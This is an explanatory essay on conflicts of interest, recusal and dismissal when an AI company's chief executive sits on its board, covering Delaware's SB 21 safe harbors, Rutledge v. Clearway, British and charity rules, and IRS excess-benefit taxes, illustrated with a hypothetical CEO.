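# Conflicts of interest and recusal when an AI company's chief executive sits on the board that judges him

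## Why a chief executive can end up judging himself

A company's board of directors hires the chief executive, sets his pay and can dismiss him. The chief executive usually sits on that board too. Most of the time this causes no trouble, because he and the other directors want the same thing for the company. But some decisions are about him, such as whether he keeps his job, what he earns, or whether the company should buy from a business he owns. In those decisions he has a conflict of interest, a personal stake that could pull against his duty to the company. The usual remedy is recusal, which means withdrawing from the decision. Under full recusal, he doesn't vote, join the discussion, see the confidential papers or contact the staff working on the matter.

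### Directors, officers and shareholders

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors, who sit on the board and decide by vote. Officers run the company day to day, and the chief executive is the most senior officer. One person can be a shareholder, a director and an officer at the same time. Delaware law governs or once governed most of the big American AI companies. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do. Spencer Stuart (2025), an executive search firm that surveys the boards of S&P 500 companies every year, describes a board's usual work as overseeing and advising management, guiding long-term strategy, planning the chief executive's succession and watching over risk and legal compliance.

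A board can normally dismiss an officer by a majority vote of the directors present, but Delaware gives the power to remove directors to the shareholders. A chief executive who sits on the board can therefore remain a director after the board fires him.

According to Spencer Stuart, the average S&P 500 board had 10.7 directors in 2025, and 86% of directors were independent under stock exchange rules (broadly, they did not work for the company or do significant business with it). On 65% of boards, only one director was not independent, usually the chief executive. The chief executive also chaired the board at 39% of companies, down from 73% in 2004. Mishra writes in *Proxy Season 2026* that the routine practice of giving chief executives a board seat may now limit any further rise in board independence.

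The best reason to give the chief executive a board seat is that the other directors need his information. Outside directors meet seven or eight times a year and depend heavily on what management tells them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. With the chief executive on the board, the others can at least question the person who knows the most about the company. The seat also gives him more authority with investors, business partners and his own staff, because he takes part in the company's final decisions.

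A founder whom investors badly want to keep can also negotiate for a board seat. Delaware law lets the company's charter protect that seat by giving one class of shares the right to elect its own director. Only the holders of that class can then remove the director without cause, so a founder who holds most of the class decides whether he stays on the board. The charter can also give a particular director more than one vote.

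Every director, including the chief executive, owes the company and its shareholders two duties, which the State of Delaware sets out in a short public guide, *The Delaware Way*. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before they decide and to read management's papers critically. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. The guide's examples of disloyalty include pushing the company into an unfair deal in which the director has an interest and taking unreasonable steps to keep a board seat.

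Courts enforce directors' duty of loyalty much more strictly than their duty of care. They generally find a breach of care only where directors were grossly negligent, and even then a company's charter can spare directors from paying damages, which it cannot do for disloyalty. The two duties conflict when a board is deciding about its own chief executive. The other directors need facts to meet their duty of care, but the person who has those facts is the one whose interest they need to keep from influencing the result.

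### His job, his pay and his other businesses

Decisions about the chief executive's job include discipline, removal and, occasionally, his return after a removal. They can affect his income, as well as his reputation and his control over the company, which a founder may value more. They tend to come suddenly, often on disputed facts, and no one can check them against a market price.

The board decides the chief executive's pay on a schedule and can compare it, at least roughly, with pay at other companies. When the company buys from, sells to, lends to or merges with a business in which he has a stake, lawyers call the deal a related-party transaction. He may gain as an owner of that business what the company loses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks companies in its *Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023) to publish their directors' other board seats, the pay of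 directors and key executives, and each material related-party transaction. Investors can then look for conflicts themselves, but disclosure doesn't settle who should vote.

The same director can have a conflict of interest one month and not the next. Suppose a company's board consists of its chief executive, Ines Holm, and six outsiders. In March the board votes on renting a data centre from a supplier with no ties to any director. Holm led the negotiations and understands the engineering, so the board is better off with her vote. In April the board considers a similar contract from a second supplier, in which Holm owns a 30% stake. She is as competent as she was in March, but every dollar the company overpays now adds up to thirty cents to the value of her stake. In May the board considers her bonus, and in June it hears a complaint that she misled directors about a safety test. She has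 a conflict in April, May and June, but not in July, when the board votes on opening an office in Toronto.

With all seven directors present, a motion needs four votes. If Holm votes for her own supplier's contract, it needs only three of the six outside directors. If she leaves the room, a majority of the remaining six is still four, so the contract needs four outside directors. Her vote makes no difference on a motion to dismiss her, which needs four outside directors whether she votes no or leaves.

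On a board of six, dismissing the chief executive takes four of the other five directors if she stays in the meeting and three if she leaves, because Delaware counts a majority of those present. Staying therefore has the effect of a no vote, even if she says nothing. Whether the board has six members or seven, she can also argue, or supply some facts and leave out others, which may matter more than her one vote.

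### A very old rule

The objection to Holm's voting on her own bonus goes back to Roman law. Orth (2023), writing about the disqualification of judges, finds it in the *Corpus Juris Civilis*, the emperor Justinian's legal compilation. Lawyers still quote it in Latin as *nemo iudex in sua causa*, "no one should be judge in his own cause."

The leading English case is *Dr. Bonham's Case*, decided in 1610. Thomas Bonham, a doctor of medicine from Cambridge, practised in London without the approval of the College of Physicians, which controlled licensing there. The College examined him, judged him unfit, fined him and, when he carried on, jailed him. Bonham sued for false imprisonment and won. Chief Justice Coke gave several reasons, most of them about the wording of the College's charter, but later lawyers remembered his objection that the College's censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and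 parties" at once. The censors passed sentence, issued the summons and had a claim to half the fine.

The law professor Adrian Vermeule (2012) points out in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* that this money presumably went to the College's treasury, not to the censors themselves. If so, a chief executive who votes on his own salary has a more direct conflict of interest than the censors had in the case that made the rule famous.

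Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons for the rule against judging one's own case, in a passage of *Leviathan* that the legal historian D. E. C. Yale quotes in *Iudex in Propria Causa* (1974). The first is that people act for their own benefit, so no one is a fit arbitrator of his own dispute. The second is that even if someone were fit, fairness would require letting the other side be judge too, and the dispute would never end. James Madison used the first reason in *Federalist 10* (1787), one of the essays that argued for the American constitution, writing that self-interest would bias a man's judgment and quite possibly corrupt his integrity. He thought groups were even less fit than individuals to be both judge and party, and he had legislatures in mind. By 1801 Thomas Jefferson's manual for the Senate applied the principle to legislators' votes on matters in which they had a personal interest.

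Ordinary meeting practice is less strict. *Art. VIII. Vote*, the voting chapter in Henry Robert's 1915 revision of the standard American manual, *Robert's Rules of Order*, generally bars a member from voting on matters in which he has a direct personal stake, financial or otherwise. But he may vote for himself for any office, and he may vote when other members are in the same position, as on a pay rise for everyone. Robert explained that without these exceptions, a society could never vote to hold a banquet, and a small faction could take over by bringing charges against everybody else, who would then have no vote. However, a member whom the assembly has ordered to stand trial loses his vote until the case is over.

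A later edition of Robert's Rules, which Wechsler quotes in *Robert's Rules Has a Conflict of Interest Rule for Local Governments*, limits the rule to an interest "not common to other members". According to the Robert's Rules of Order *Frequently Asked Questions*, a member with such an interest should not vote, but nobody can compel him to abstain.

Under these rules, a chief executive could vote for himself when the board fills his office. He could also vote on a fee that goes to every director, and Delaware does let boards set their own members' pay. He should abstain from the vote on his salary, and he would lose his vote if the board put him on trial. The exception for elections makes some sense, because rival candidates who are members can vote for themselves too, which meets Hobbes's point about fairness. But a chief executive facing dismissal has no such rival. Robert's Rules are only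 a default, and give way to statute and to an organisation's own bylaws. Delaware's statute doesn't completely forbid an interested director from voting, but sets conditions under which the decision is safe from challenge.

### When the rule should give way

Vermeule thinks people take the maxim that no one should judge his own case far too seriously. He calls it a "misleading half-truth" and lists places where American public law ignores it. Members of Congress set their own salaries. Federal judges rule on motions that ask them to step aside for bias. Agencies bring cases and then decide them. Sometimes no impartial judge exists. When a lawsuit will determine the pay of every federal judge, for example, any federal judge who hears it has a stake. In other cases an outsider could decide, but the harm would outweigh the benefit. At the constitutional convention of 1787, Madison thought it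 indecent for legislators to pay themselves from public money. The obvious alternative was to have the states pay them, but Alexander Hamilton warned that those who pay become the masters of those they pay. The convention let Congress set its own salaries.

According to Vermeule, barring people from judging their own cases can mean losing expertise, independence or energy, on top of the expense of finding someone else to decide. He is writing about government, and I don't think all of this applies to a company.

 

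Expertise is the strongest reason to let a chief executive vote on his own case, since he often knows more than the rest of the board put together. But the board can use his knowledge without giving him a vote, by questioning him and then deciding after he leaves the room. It loses something this way only if the directors don't know enough to ask the right questions or if he gives slanted answers, and letting him vote would fix neither problem.

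The argument from independence applies poorly to a chief executive. Congress needs protection from the states and the president because the constitution makes them rivals, but a chief executive works for the board, which is meant to have power over his job and pay. A founder could still argue that without a say in decisions about himself, he is at risk from investors' nominees who may care more about the next sale of shares than about his long-term plan.

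Speed matters much more in some decisions than in others. Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon rebels on the ground that "the loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal". A board also loses time when it hands a decision to a few disinterested directors with their own lawyers. That delay could hurt in a takeover fight or a competition for scarce chips, but it won't hurt much when the board is setting an annual bonus. Vermeule's point about energy also includes motive, since people with a stake work harder. A founder with money in two companies may spot a useful deal between them that nobody else would have looked for. This is a reason to let him propose the deal, but only a weak reason to let him approve it.

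The strongest part of Vermeule's argument is that there may be no impartial judge, but this seldom applies to a company board. Where the chief executive is the only insider, as on most S&P 500 boards, about nine other directors can decide without him. Boards should still worry about one of Vermeule's examples, in which politicians set up an independent commission to draw voting districts and have strong reason to fill it with people who suit them. Chief executives often help choose directors too, and Spencer Stuart recommends that boards consult them on the choice, so some of the six outsiders who judge Ines Holm may owe their seats to her.

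Vermeule advises asking what a further precaution would add to the protections already in place. In a listed company, these include shareholders' power to vote directors out and sell their shares. Such protections are weaker at an AI lab with a public-purpose mission. Shareholders have much less reason to punish a chief executive who makes them money by neglecting the mission than one who loses their money, and the public has no vote. The board can dismiss him, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in November 2023, and it may be the only body inside the company that can overrule him when the mission and the business conflict.

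## How recusal works, step by step, and what the law attaches to it

Charities use Form 1023 to apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for exemption from US federal income tax. The form's instructions include a model policy for handling conflicts, the *Sample Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023). Charities don't have to adopt it, but the IRS's *Form 1023* guidance recommends it as protection against accusations that insiders are profiting from their positions. The policy doesn't bind ordinary companies, but it sets out most steps of a recusal in order, and nearly every step is stricter than Delaware's company law.

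In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 sets the duties of company directors. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, publishes guidance for trustees, who do the job of directors.

### Disclosing the stake and deciding whether it matters

In April, Ines Holm's company may rent a data centre from a supplier in which she owns 30%. Under the IRS policy, she must tell the other directors about the stake and gets the chance to give them all the material facts. The duty also covers interests she holds through family or investments, and any stake she might acquire in a business that is still negotiating with the company.

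Section 177 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to declare the "nature and extent" of her interest before the company enters into a deal, and to make another declaration if the first becomes inaccurate. Holm would have to declare the size of her stake in the supplier, and declare again if she raised it to 45% during the talks. She needn't declare an interest in her own employment terms when the board or its committee is considering them, presumably because everyone already knows about it. Before this section took effect, a director needed the shareholders' authorisation to have such an interest, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006).

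If Holm stays silent, none of the later steps happens, because nobody knows to ask her to leave. People sometimes stay silent because they don't realise they have a conflict. In the Charity Commission's *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in charities* (2026), a case manager says that trustees struggle most with recognising a conflict, and that they assume it matters only when someone is acting dishonestly. His example is a trustee whose husband offers to paint the village hall for half the usual price, which is a conflict even though the charity saves money.

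The other directors then decide whether Holm's interest is a conflict, since under the IRS policy a financial interest isn't automatically one. She answers their questions and leaves, and they discuss the matter and vote. They might reasonably ignore a few hundred dollars' worth of shares in a giant listed supplier, but not a 30% stake in a small one. If Holm decided this herself, she would be judging her own case at an earlier stage, like the federal judges on Vermeule's list who rule on motions to remove them.

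Section 177 covers contracts between the director and the company. FSP Law's *Directors' conflicts of interest* explains that section 175 covers most other conflicts. It would apply if Holm wanted to join a competitor's board. The other directors can authorise that, but in a public company only if a provision in its constitution allows it. Under *A company's directors*, the part of the Act that contains section 175, the authorisation is valid only if the meeting has a quorum without her and the motion would pass without her vote.

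### Papers, the room and the staff

The IRS policy has no rule about confidential papers. This is a serious gap when the organisation is negotiating with a director's own business, because a memo giving the highest rent the board will pay is worth money to Holm's supplier. The Charity Commission's *Identifying and managing conflicts of interest in a charity* describes a similar case, in which a man is a trustee of two care-home charities bidding for the same contract. He gains nothing personally, but the Commission rates the conflict as high risk because what he learns at one charity could help the other.

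Keeping papers from a Delaware director takes some planning, because every director has a right to inspect the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the position. A company that refuses must prove that the purpose is improper. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), better known as SB 21, left that right in place. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's corporate disputes, recognised three limits on a director's access to the board's legal advice. The director can agree to a limit in advance, the board can openly form a special committee with its own lawyers, or the director and the board can be so plainly at odds that the director can't expect to share the board's lawyer. For Holm's contract, the simplest course is for her to agree in writing, on the day she discloses, that she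 won't receive the papers.

Next she leaves the room. The IRS policy lets her present the case for the contract first, but she must stay out for both the discussion and the vote. Directors who think the rent is too high will find it easier to say so if the landlord isn't listening. If she stayed, she would also learn who spoke against her, and she controls much of what those directors hear about the company for the rest of the year.

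The Charity Commission treats leaving the discussion as the minimum for any financial conflict. A trustee with a mild conflict of loyalty, for example because the decision affects a friend or another charity, may sometimes stay in the room but may not vote. Two law firms think the Commission has gone too far. Withers' *Charity Commission issues updated guidance on conflicts of interest* points out that some charities' constitutions let a conflicted trustee take part in the decision. Mills & Reeve raise the case of a membership charity whose trustees are all members and have to set the subscription. All of them have a financial stake, so if every conflicted trustee left, nobody could decide. Robert's Rules avoid that problem by making an exception for interests that all the members share.

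Holm can still influence the decision from outside the room. She can telephone directors the night before. She can also tell her finance chief which competing suppliers to include in the comparison, or say nothing and rely on his knowing that she sets his bonus. The IRS policy prohibits none of this. Under the policy, the chair can appoint a disinterested person or committee to look into alternatives, and the board must find out whether it could reasonably get a better deal from someone without a conflict. In a company, where almost all the staff work for the chief executive, the board should also name someone else for them to report to on this matter. Otherwise, the six disinterested directors may vote on figures that she chose.

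### The vote, the quorum and the minutes

The disinterested directors then decide by majority vote whether the deal is in the organisation's interest, for its own benefit, and fair and reasonable. The IRS policy also bars a director from voting on her own pay, though she may give information about it.

Boards can also act without meeting, by written consent, but a director can't recuse herself from that process. Delaware's default rule requires every director to sign, so a conflicted director must either take part by signing or block the action by refusing. For her to recuse herself, the board needs to hold a meeting or act through a committee.

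The quorum is the minimum number of directors who must attend for a meeting to make decisions. The Charity Commission wants charities to leave a conflicted trustee out of the count, and the standard constitution for British private companies does the same for a director with an interest in a deal. If too few trustees remain, the charity may have to recruit more before it can decide anything. Delaware law lets the board count interested directors, which helps a small board keep making decisions but also gives the interested director a reason to stay in the meeting.

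The last step is to write the minutes, which under the IRS policy should record who had an interest and what it was, whether the board found a conflict, who was present for the discussion and the vote, what alternatives the directors considered, and how the vote went. The Charity Commission's case manager warns trustees not to "quietly step back from a vote at the last minute", because the conflict has to be on the record. Without that record, directors who behaved perfectly may have no way to prove it. SB 21 gave Delaware companies a further reason to keep minutes. Under the new rules, a shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect a company's board minutes and board papers but not much else. If the company has no minutes, the court may order it to hand over records that serve the same purpose, which could well mean directors' emails.

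If trustees of an English charity mishandle a conflict of interest, their decision may be invalid, and they may have to repay the charity's losses with their own money. The Charity Commission also disqualified trustees of the Captain Tom Foundation, where repeated failures to manage conflicts led to personal benefit for the people involved.

### How Delaware courts review a conflicted decision

Delaware law seldom requires a director to leave a meeting. Holm may attend, argue for the contract and vote for it, and the contract can still be valid. But his participation affects how closely a judge will examine it if a shareholder sues.

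In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), Justice Gary Traynor of the Delaware Supreme Court describes the most lenient and the strictest standards for reviewing directors' decisions. The most lenient is the business judgment rule, under which judges presume that the directors were faithful to their duties. If the directors were disinterested, informed and acting in good faith, the court leaves their decision alone even if it turned out badly. The strictest is entire fairness, which requires the defendants to prove that both the price and the process were fair to the company and its shareholders.

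The choice between business judgment review and entire fairness review often matters more than the facts. A judge can dismiss a business judgment case at the start. Entire fairness cases usually survive the first motion to dismiss because they depend on details that come out only later. The defendants then face the cost of producing documents, giving testimony and perhaps going to trial, and many would rather settle, whether or not the deal was fair.

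Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law covers conflicted transactions, and SB 21 rewrote it in March 2025. The old version only stopped a court from cancelling a contract solely because a director had an interest in it. Under the new version, if the company follows one of three safe-harbor routes, no court may award damages against a director or officer, or grant equitable relief (such as an order cancelling the deal), because of the conflict.

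The first route is approval by directors. All members of the board, or of a board committee, must know the material facts about the interest and the deal, including any part the interested director played in starting or negotiating it. A majority of the disinterested directors then serving must vote in favour, in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board is interested, it must send the deal to a committee of at least two directors, each of whom the board has determined to be disinterested.

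Disinterested shareholders can approve the deal instead, by a majority of the votes they cast, provided they are informed and not coerced. If they own 60 million shares and vote 30 million of them, just over 15 million in favor are enough, about a quarter of the shares they own. They may also approve the deal after it is made.

The third route is to show that the deal was fair to the company and its shareholders. In *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law*, Noreuil, Massengill and Stanger expect courts to interpret "fair" in light of the entire fairness test. A board that skips the first two routes therefore faces roughly the same test as it would have before SB 21.

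None of the three requires Holm to leave the room, give up the papers or stay away from the staff. These steps still have legal value as evidence. A shareholder will find it much harder to show that the directors acted in bad faith, or didn't know the material facts, if Holm was absent and a lawyer the board itself chose ran the negotiations.

### Seven directors, three of them interested

Suppose two of the six outsiders on Holm's board have also invested in her supplier. Three directors are interested and four are not. The company keeps Delaware's default rules, under which a quorum is a majority of all seven directors and a motion passes with a majority of those present. The safe harbor separately requires approval by a majority of the four disinterested directors, which is three.

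| Who is in the room | Quorum of four? | Yes votes to pass the motion | Disinterested yes votes for the safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, all voting | Yes | 4, from anyone | 3 |
| All seven, with the interested three abstaining | Yes | 4, so every disinterested director | 3 |
| The four disinterested directors | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Three disinterested directors, with the fourth away | No | No vote possible | No vote possible |
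| Three disinterested directors and one interested director who abstains | Yes | 3 | 3 |

When all seven directors vote, the three investors need only one more vote to pass the contract. With only that one, the contract is valid but lacks the protection of the first route, because just one of the four disinterested directors approved it. If the investors stay and abstain, they make the contract harder to pass, because it then needs the votes of all four other directors. If they leave, three votes are enough to satisfy both tests.

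The board could also give the decision to a committee of three disinterested directors, two of whom could approve the contract. This solves the problem of papers, because the committee can keep its own, and one absence would not break the quorum. But two of the seven directors could then bind the company, so it matters a great deal who chooses the committee's members.

If a fourth director had invested, a majority of the board would have a conflict of interest and the law would require a committee. The same board would decide which directors counted as disinterested.

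### Who counts as disinterested

Under the amended section 144, a director is disinterested if he isn't a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. For a director, an interest or relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of his judgment. The relationship can be family, financial, professional or of some other kind, so a close friendship could qualify.

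Proving that a director isn't disinterested is harder at a company listed on a stock exchange. If the board has determined that he meets the exchange's independence rules, the court must presume that he is disinterested in any deal to which he isn't a party. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". Under SB 21, nomination by an interested person also isn't, by itself, evidence against a director. So if Holm's company were listed, a shareholder couldn't overcome the presumption merely by showing that she had picked the outsiders who approved her contract.

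Holm's college roommate could easily pass the exchange's rules, which mostly test a director's ties to the company. A shareholder could still rebut the presumption by proving the friendship in detail, but SB 21 also limited the documents he can demand before suing. He can get minutes, board papers and the questionnaires directors fill in about their independence, but generally not the messages that would show how close two people are. Together, the presumption and the document limits protect chief executives at listed companies considerably more than either would alone. Directors of private companies don't get the presumption.

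### Rutledge v. Clearway

The first big challenge to SB 21 came six weeks after the governor signed it. Thomas Drew Rutledge owned shares in Clearway Energy, Inc., which had bought an asset connected with an Idaho wind project from its majority owner. The price was $107 million, and the deal closed at $117 million. A mostly conflicted board had judged certain directors independent, a committee of those directors approved the deal, and the public shareholders had no separate vote. Rutledge sued the majority owner and Clearway's former chief executive, alleging that Clearway had overpaid. No court has yet ruled on that allegation. The Delaware Supreme Court took up only two questions about whether the new law was constitutional.

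Rutledge first argued that the safe harbors unlawfully took power away from the Court of Chancery. The state constitution gives that court its equity jurisdiction, the power to do justice where fixed legal rules fall short. He relied on a 1951 case, *DuPont v. DuPont*, in which the state Supreme Court stopped the legislature from moving wives' claims for financial support to a family court that offered a worse remedy. On 27 February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the comparison because, under SB 21, the Court of Chancery still hears these suits and still decides whether a company has met the conditions of a safe harbor. The justices also noted that the legislature had limited directors' liability before. In the 1980s, after a ruling alarmed boards and their insurers, it let companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness.

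Rutledge's second argument was that the law couldn't apply to deals made before it passed. The court held that it could apply to them, except in cases already pending on 17 February 2025. He could still sue over the wind project, under less favourable rules, and nobody has a right to keep the old rules.

The decision was unanimous, according to Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments*, and it settles that Delaware may have this law. The justices presume that statutes are constitutional and asked only whether Rutledge had overcome that presumption. They gave no opinion on whether the law is wise.

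### Is SB 21 a good law?

The law's supporters mostly argue that it adds predictability. Delaware's judges had developed procedures that let boards earn lighter review, but Noreuil and colleagues call them "often labyrinthine", and companies could lose protection through a technical mistake. Skadden's *Delaware amendments provide safe harbors* (2025) adds that the law restores deference to disinterested directors and should cut down on long shareholder suits. Aiello, Neuwirth and colleagues (2025), in *Delaware Enacts Conflict Transaction Safe Harbors and Curbs Stockholder Inspection Rights*, also describe the amendments as an attempt to prevent a possible wave of companies moving to other states. That explains why the legislature acted, but it isn't much of a reason to think the rules are good for shareholders, since managers have a large say in where a company incorporates.

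The better argument for SB 21 is that defending a fair deal in court can cost as much as defending an unfair one. If a board has found directors with no stake in the deal, told them everything about it and let them reject it, it is hard to see why the company should then pay for years of litigation.

Eight legal academics supporting Rutledge responded to this in *Brief of Amici Curiae Corporate Law Academics in Support of Appellant* (Alon-Beck, An and colleagues, 2025), arguing that the law rewards boards for setting up a committee correctly, whatever the committee then does. Their best example is Southern Peru, a mining company whose controlling shareholder offered to sell it another mining business for $3.1 billion. The special committee's members were independent, but they worked hard to justify the original asking price, and the judge awarded $1.26 billion plus interest. Under SB 21,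 the academics say, the suit would probably have failed at the outset because the committee had approved the deal.

They are probably right about that case. A plaintiff could still argue that a committee had been grossly negligent, but would have to prove more than bad bargaining. Southern Peru also matters for chief executives who control no votes, because it shows that people with no stake can still adopt the point of view of the person they are negotiating with. Recusal wouldn't have helped, since the committee was already negotiating without him.

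The brief's second example is weaker. Executives of CytoDyn, a drug company, removed several independent directors and then got the board's unanimous approval for stock options covering about 40% of the company's equity. After shareholders sued, a settlement cancelled roughly 80% of the challenged awards. The academics claim that under SB 21 such executives could protect themselves by adding one disinterested director and getting his approval. But when a majority of the board is conflicted, the law requires a committee of at least two directors. Even so, one director's vote might be enough if the other member of a two-person committee turned out to be compromised. In a footnote about the matching rule for controlling stockholders, the Delaware Supreme Court explained that a committee's approval can stand even if a judge later rejects the board's view that one member was independent, as long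 as a majority of the members who were independent voted yes.

The academics also cite a study by Kenneth Khoo and Roberto Tallarita, who found that the 1,000 largest Delaware companies lost more than $700 billion in market value just after the legislature announced SB 21. Studies of this kind compare share prices around an announcement with the prices expected from movements in the wider market, so they also pick up anything else that affected the same companies in those days. Alon-Beck and colleagues admit that the causal link isn't definitive. Seven scholars who defended the legislature's power to pass the law, but took no position on its merits, called the use of the study "irrelevant, incomplete, and misguided" (Corporate Law Professors, 2025). The figure is too uncertain to be strong evidence for either side.

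Many of the lawyers in this debate have interests of their own. The firm that filed the academics' brief disclosed in a footnote that it represents shareholders in suits that SB 21 may affect. Noreuil and his co-authors work at Mayer Brown, which represented an association of corporate governance professionals on the other side.

SB 21 probably changed less than claimed for a chief executive like Holm, who controls no large block of votes. Its biggest changes concern controlling stockholders, and Delaware courts already tended to apply the business judgment rule when a disinterested majority of a fully informed board approved a director's deal.

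### Stricter rules for nonprofits

A charity has no shareholders to sue when a director enriches himself, so the law relies more on fixed limits, tax penalties and public officials. In California, for example, section 5227 of the Corporations Code limits "interested persons" to 49% of a public-benefit charity's board. These are people the charity has paid for work in the past 12 months, apart from reasonable pay for serving as a director, and their close relatives. A board of seven can have at most three, and a salaried chief executive counts as one.

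Section 5233 covers transactions in which a director has a material financial interest. Delaware accepts either directors' approval or fairness, while California requires both and adds other conditions. The charity must have entered into the deal for its own benefit, the terms must have been fair and reasonable, and the board must have approved the deal beforehand in good faith, knowing the material facts. The charity must also have been unable to get a better arrangement with reasonable effort, or the board must have concluded this in good faith after looking into it. If the deal doesn't meet these conditions, the charity needs approval from the state's attorney general or a court. If it has neither, a judge can make the director give back his profits.

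California also makes the vote harder to win. Section 5233 requires a majority of all the directors in office, without counting the interested directors' votes. If Holm's company were a California charity, her contract would need four yes votes out of seven, so every disinterested director would have to support it. In Delaware, three votes would be enough, or two on a committee. In California, a committee can approve the contract only when the full board can't practicably act in time, and the board must then ratify the decision at its next meeting.

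These sections are written for charities incorporated in California. OpenAI's founding nonprofit is based in California but incorporated in Delaware, so the sections may not bind it directly. However, California's attorney general supervises charitable assets that out-of-state corporations hold in California.

Section 5233 also exempts a board's decisions about what to pay its directors and officers for their work. Federal tax law covers those decisions wherever the charity is incorporated. Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes "excess benefit transactions", in which a public charity gives an insider more than it gets back. If a charity pays its chief executive $5 million for work worth $3 million, he owes a tax of 25% of the $2 million excess, or $500,000, and must also repay the excess with interest. If he doesn't repay in time, he owes a further tax of 200% of the excess, or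 $4 million. Managers who knowingly approve the payment owe 10% of the excess, up to a total of $20,000 for each transaction.

The board can protect the chief executive in advance by establishing what the regulations call a rebuttable presumption that his pay is reasonable. People with no conflict must approve the pay beforehand, rely on suitable data about what comparable organisations pay, and record their reasons within 60 days of the decision or by the next meeting, whichever is later. The IRS can then challenge the pay only with evidence strong enough to outweigh the board's data. The chief executive may meet the decision-makers to answer questions, but he must leave before they debate and vote. If he stays, the board loses the presumption under section 4958, though the IRS would still have to show that the pay was too high before taxing anyone. Delaware law is more lenient and lets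 the board keep its safe harbor even if the chief executive sits through the debate.

### Does any of this fit a dismissal?

All these rules are written for an interested director who wants the board to approve something, but a chief executive usually wants the board to reject a proposal to dismiss him.

As worded, section 144 seems to cover a dismissal. SB 21 extended it from a "contract or transaction" to any "act or transaction" involving the company and one of its directors or officers, and a firing is an act. The new definition of a material interest includes "the avoidance of a detriment", so a director who is about to lose her job isn't disinterested.

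But the safe harbor matters little if the board fires Holm against her wishes. It blocks claims that an insider's conflict tainted a decision, and no shareholder will complain that Holm's self-interest led to her firing. Holm herself may complain that the board gave her no notice, deceived her or broke the bylaws. SB 21 expressly preserves suits claiming that a board violated the corporation law, the charter or the bylaws, and Delaware's cases on notice and deception rest on other principles.

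Section 144 fits better when the board's decision favors the chief executive. If the board clears Holm after an inquiry, agrees to a generous severance package or brings her back after firing her, she gains something or avoids a loss, and a shareholder could say that her influence produced the result. The board would then want a recorded vote by a majority of its disinterested directors. But chief executives probably most often keep their jobs because the board never votes on dismissal, and in that case there may be no act for a court to review under section 144.

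The directors who vote to dismiss can have conflicts too. One may expect to take over as chief executive, and another may have money in a competitor. If two of Holm's six colleagues have such conflicts, four disinterested directors remain, and the board would want at least three of them to support the dismissal.

The nonprofit rules fit even less well, because they deal with payments and contracts, but the IRS policy has one provision that bears on discipline. If the board has reasonable cause to believe that a member hid a conflict, it must tell her why it thinks so and let her explain before acting against her. Delaware's section 144 has no equivalent.

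## Removing a chief executive who is also a director

Delaware's statute doesn't say how much warning a board must give before dismissing a chief executive who is also a director, but the state's judges have argued since 1915 about how much warning directors should get.

### Losing the job and keeping the seat

If the board dismisses Ines Holm as chief executive, she stays a director unless the shareholders remove her too. Under section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law, removing a director normally takes a majority of the voting shares, and usually also a good reason if the company elects its directors in staggered groups. So after her dismissal, Holm can still attend board meetings, read the papers and vote on her successor's plans.

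A careful board arranges, when it hires a chief executive, for her to leave the board if she loses the job. Delaware law lets a director sign a resignation that takes effect on a later event, such as the loss of her job. Investors can also agree to reserve one board seat for whoever is chief executive, though someone must still vote the successor in. A nonprofit without shareholders can let its directors remove one another, which is how OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as both director and chief executive in November 2023.

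Section 141(f) requires every director to sign a written consent, so by refusing to sign, Holm can also force her colleagues to hold a meeting, which she has a right to attend. Unless the charter forbids it, shareholders with a majority of the votes can act by written consent without asking the rest. A founder with 51% of the votes can therefore often replace directors overnight, but the directors must meet before they can dismiss him.

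The directors can vote to remove the chief executive from that office at a regular or a special meeting. Regular meetings follow a schedule fixed in advance, and the law doesn't require notice of them. Special meetings are called by someone with the power to do so, and every director must get notice. The bylaws set how many days' notice is required and whether the notice must state the meeting's purpose.

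### From missing notice to trickery

The difference goes back to *Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph Co.* (1915). In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2026), a judge of the Court of Chancery, traces the modern law to that case. In *Lippman*, a director got no notice of the company's first board meeting, didn't attend, and later challenged what the others had done there. Chancellor Curtis ruled that a special meeting is unlawful unless every director has had due notice. He wrote that each director has "the right to be heard upon all questions considered", because the absent one might have talked the majority out of its plan. On this reasoning, Holm should get a chance to argue her case even if the other six have made up their minds and her vote can't save her.

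Later judges applied the same reasoning to tricks. In *Schroder v. Scotten, Dillon Co.* (1972), the court held a meeting invalid because a director had stayed away after the chairman told him it would be postponed. Surprise alone didn't count as a trick. In a 1983 case about a Pepsi bottler, the president called a special board meeting on the spot when all the directors had come for the annual shareholders' meeting. The court let the result stand because the director who objected knew the business and could have stayed to argue.

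Between 1992 and 2007, the Court of Chancery went further in four cases about chief executives who might have stopped their boards if they had known what the boards planned. In *Koch v. Stearn* (1992), the chief executive, Stearn, controlled most of the votes and had appointed one of the directors who opposed him. The notice of the special meeting mentioned only the company's dire finances, and a director sent draft resolutions dismissing Stearn to everyone but him. The judge accepted that Stearn probably had some idea of the plan, but still found that his colleagues had tricked him. If he had seen the draft, he could have replaced his appointee and blocked the vote.

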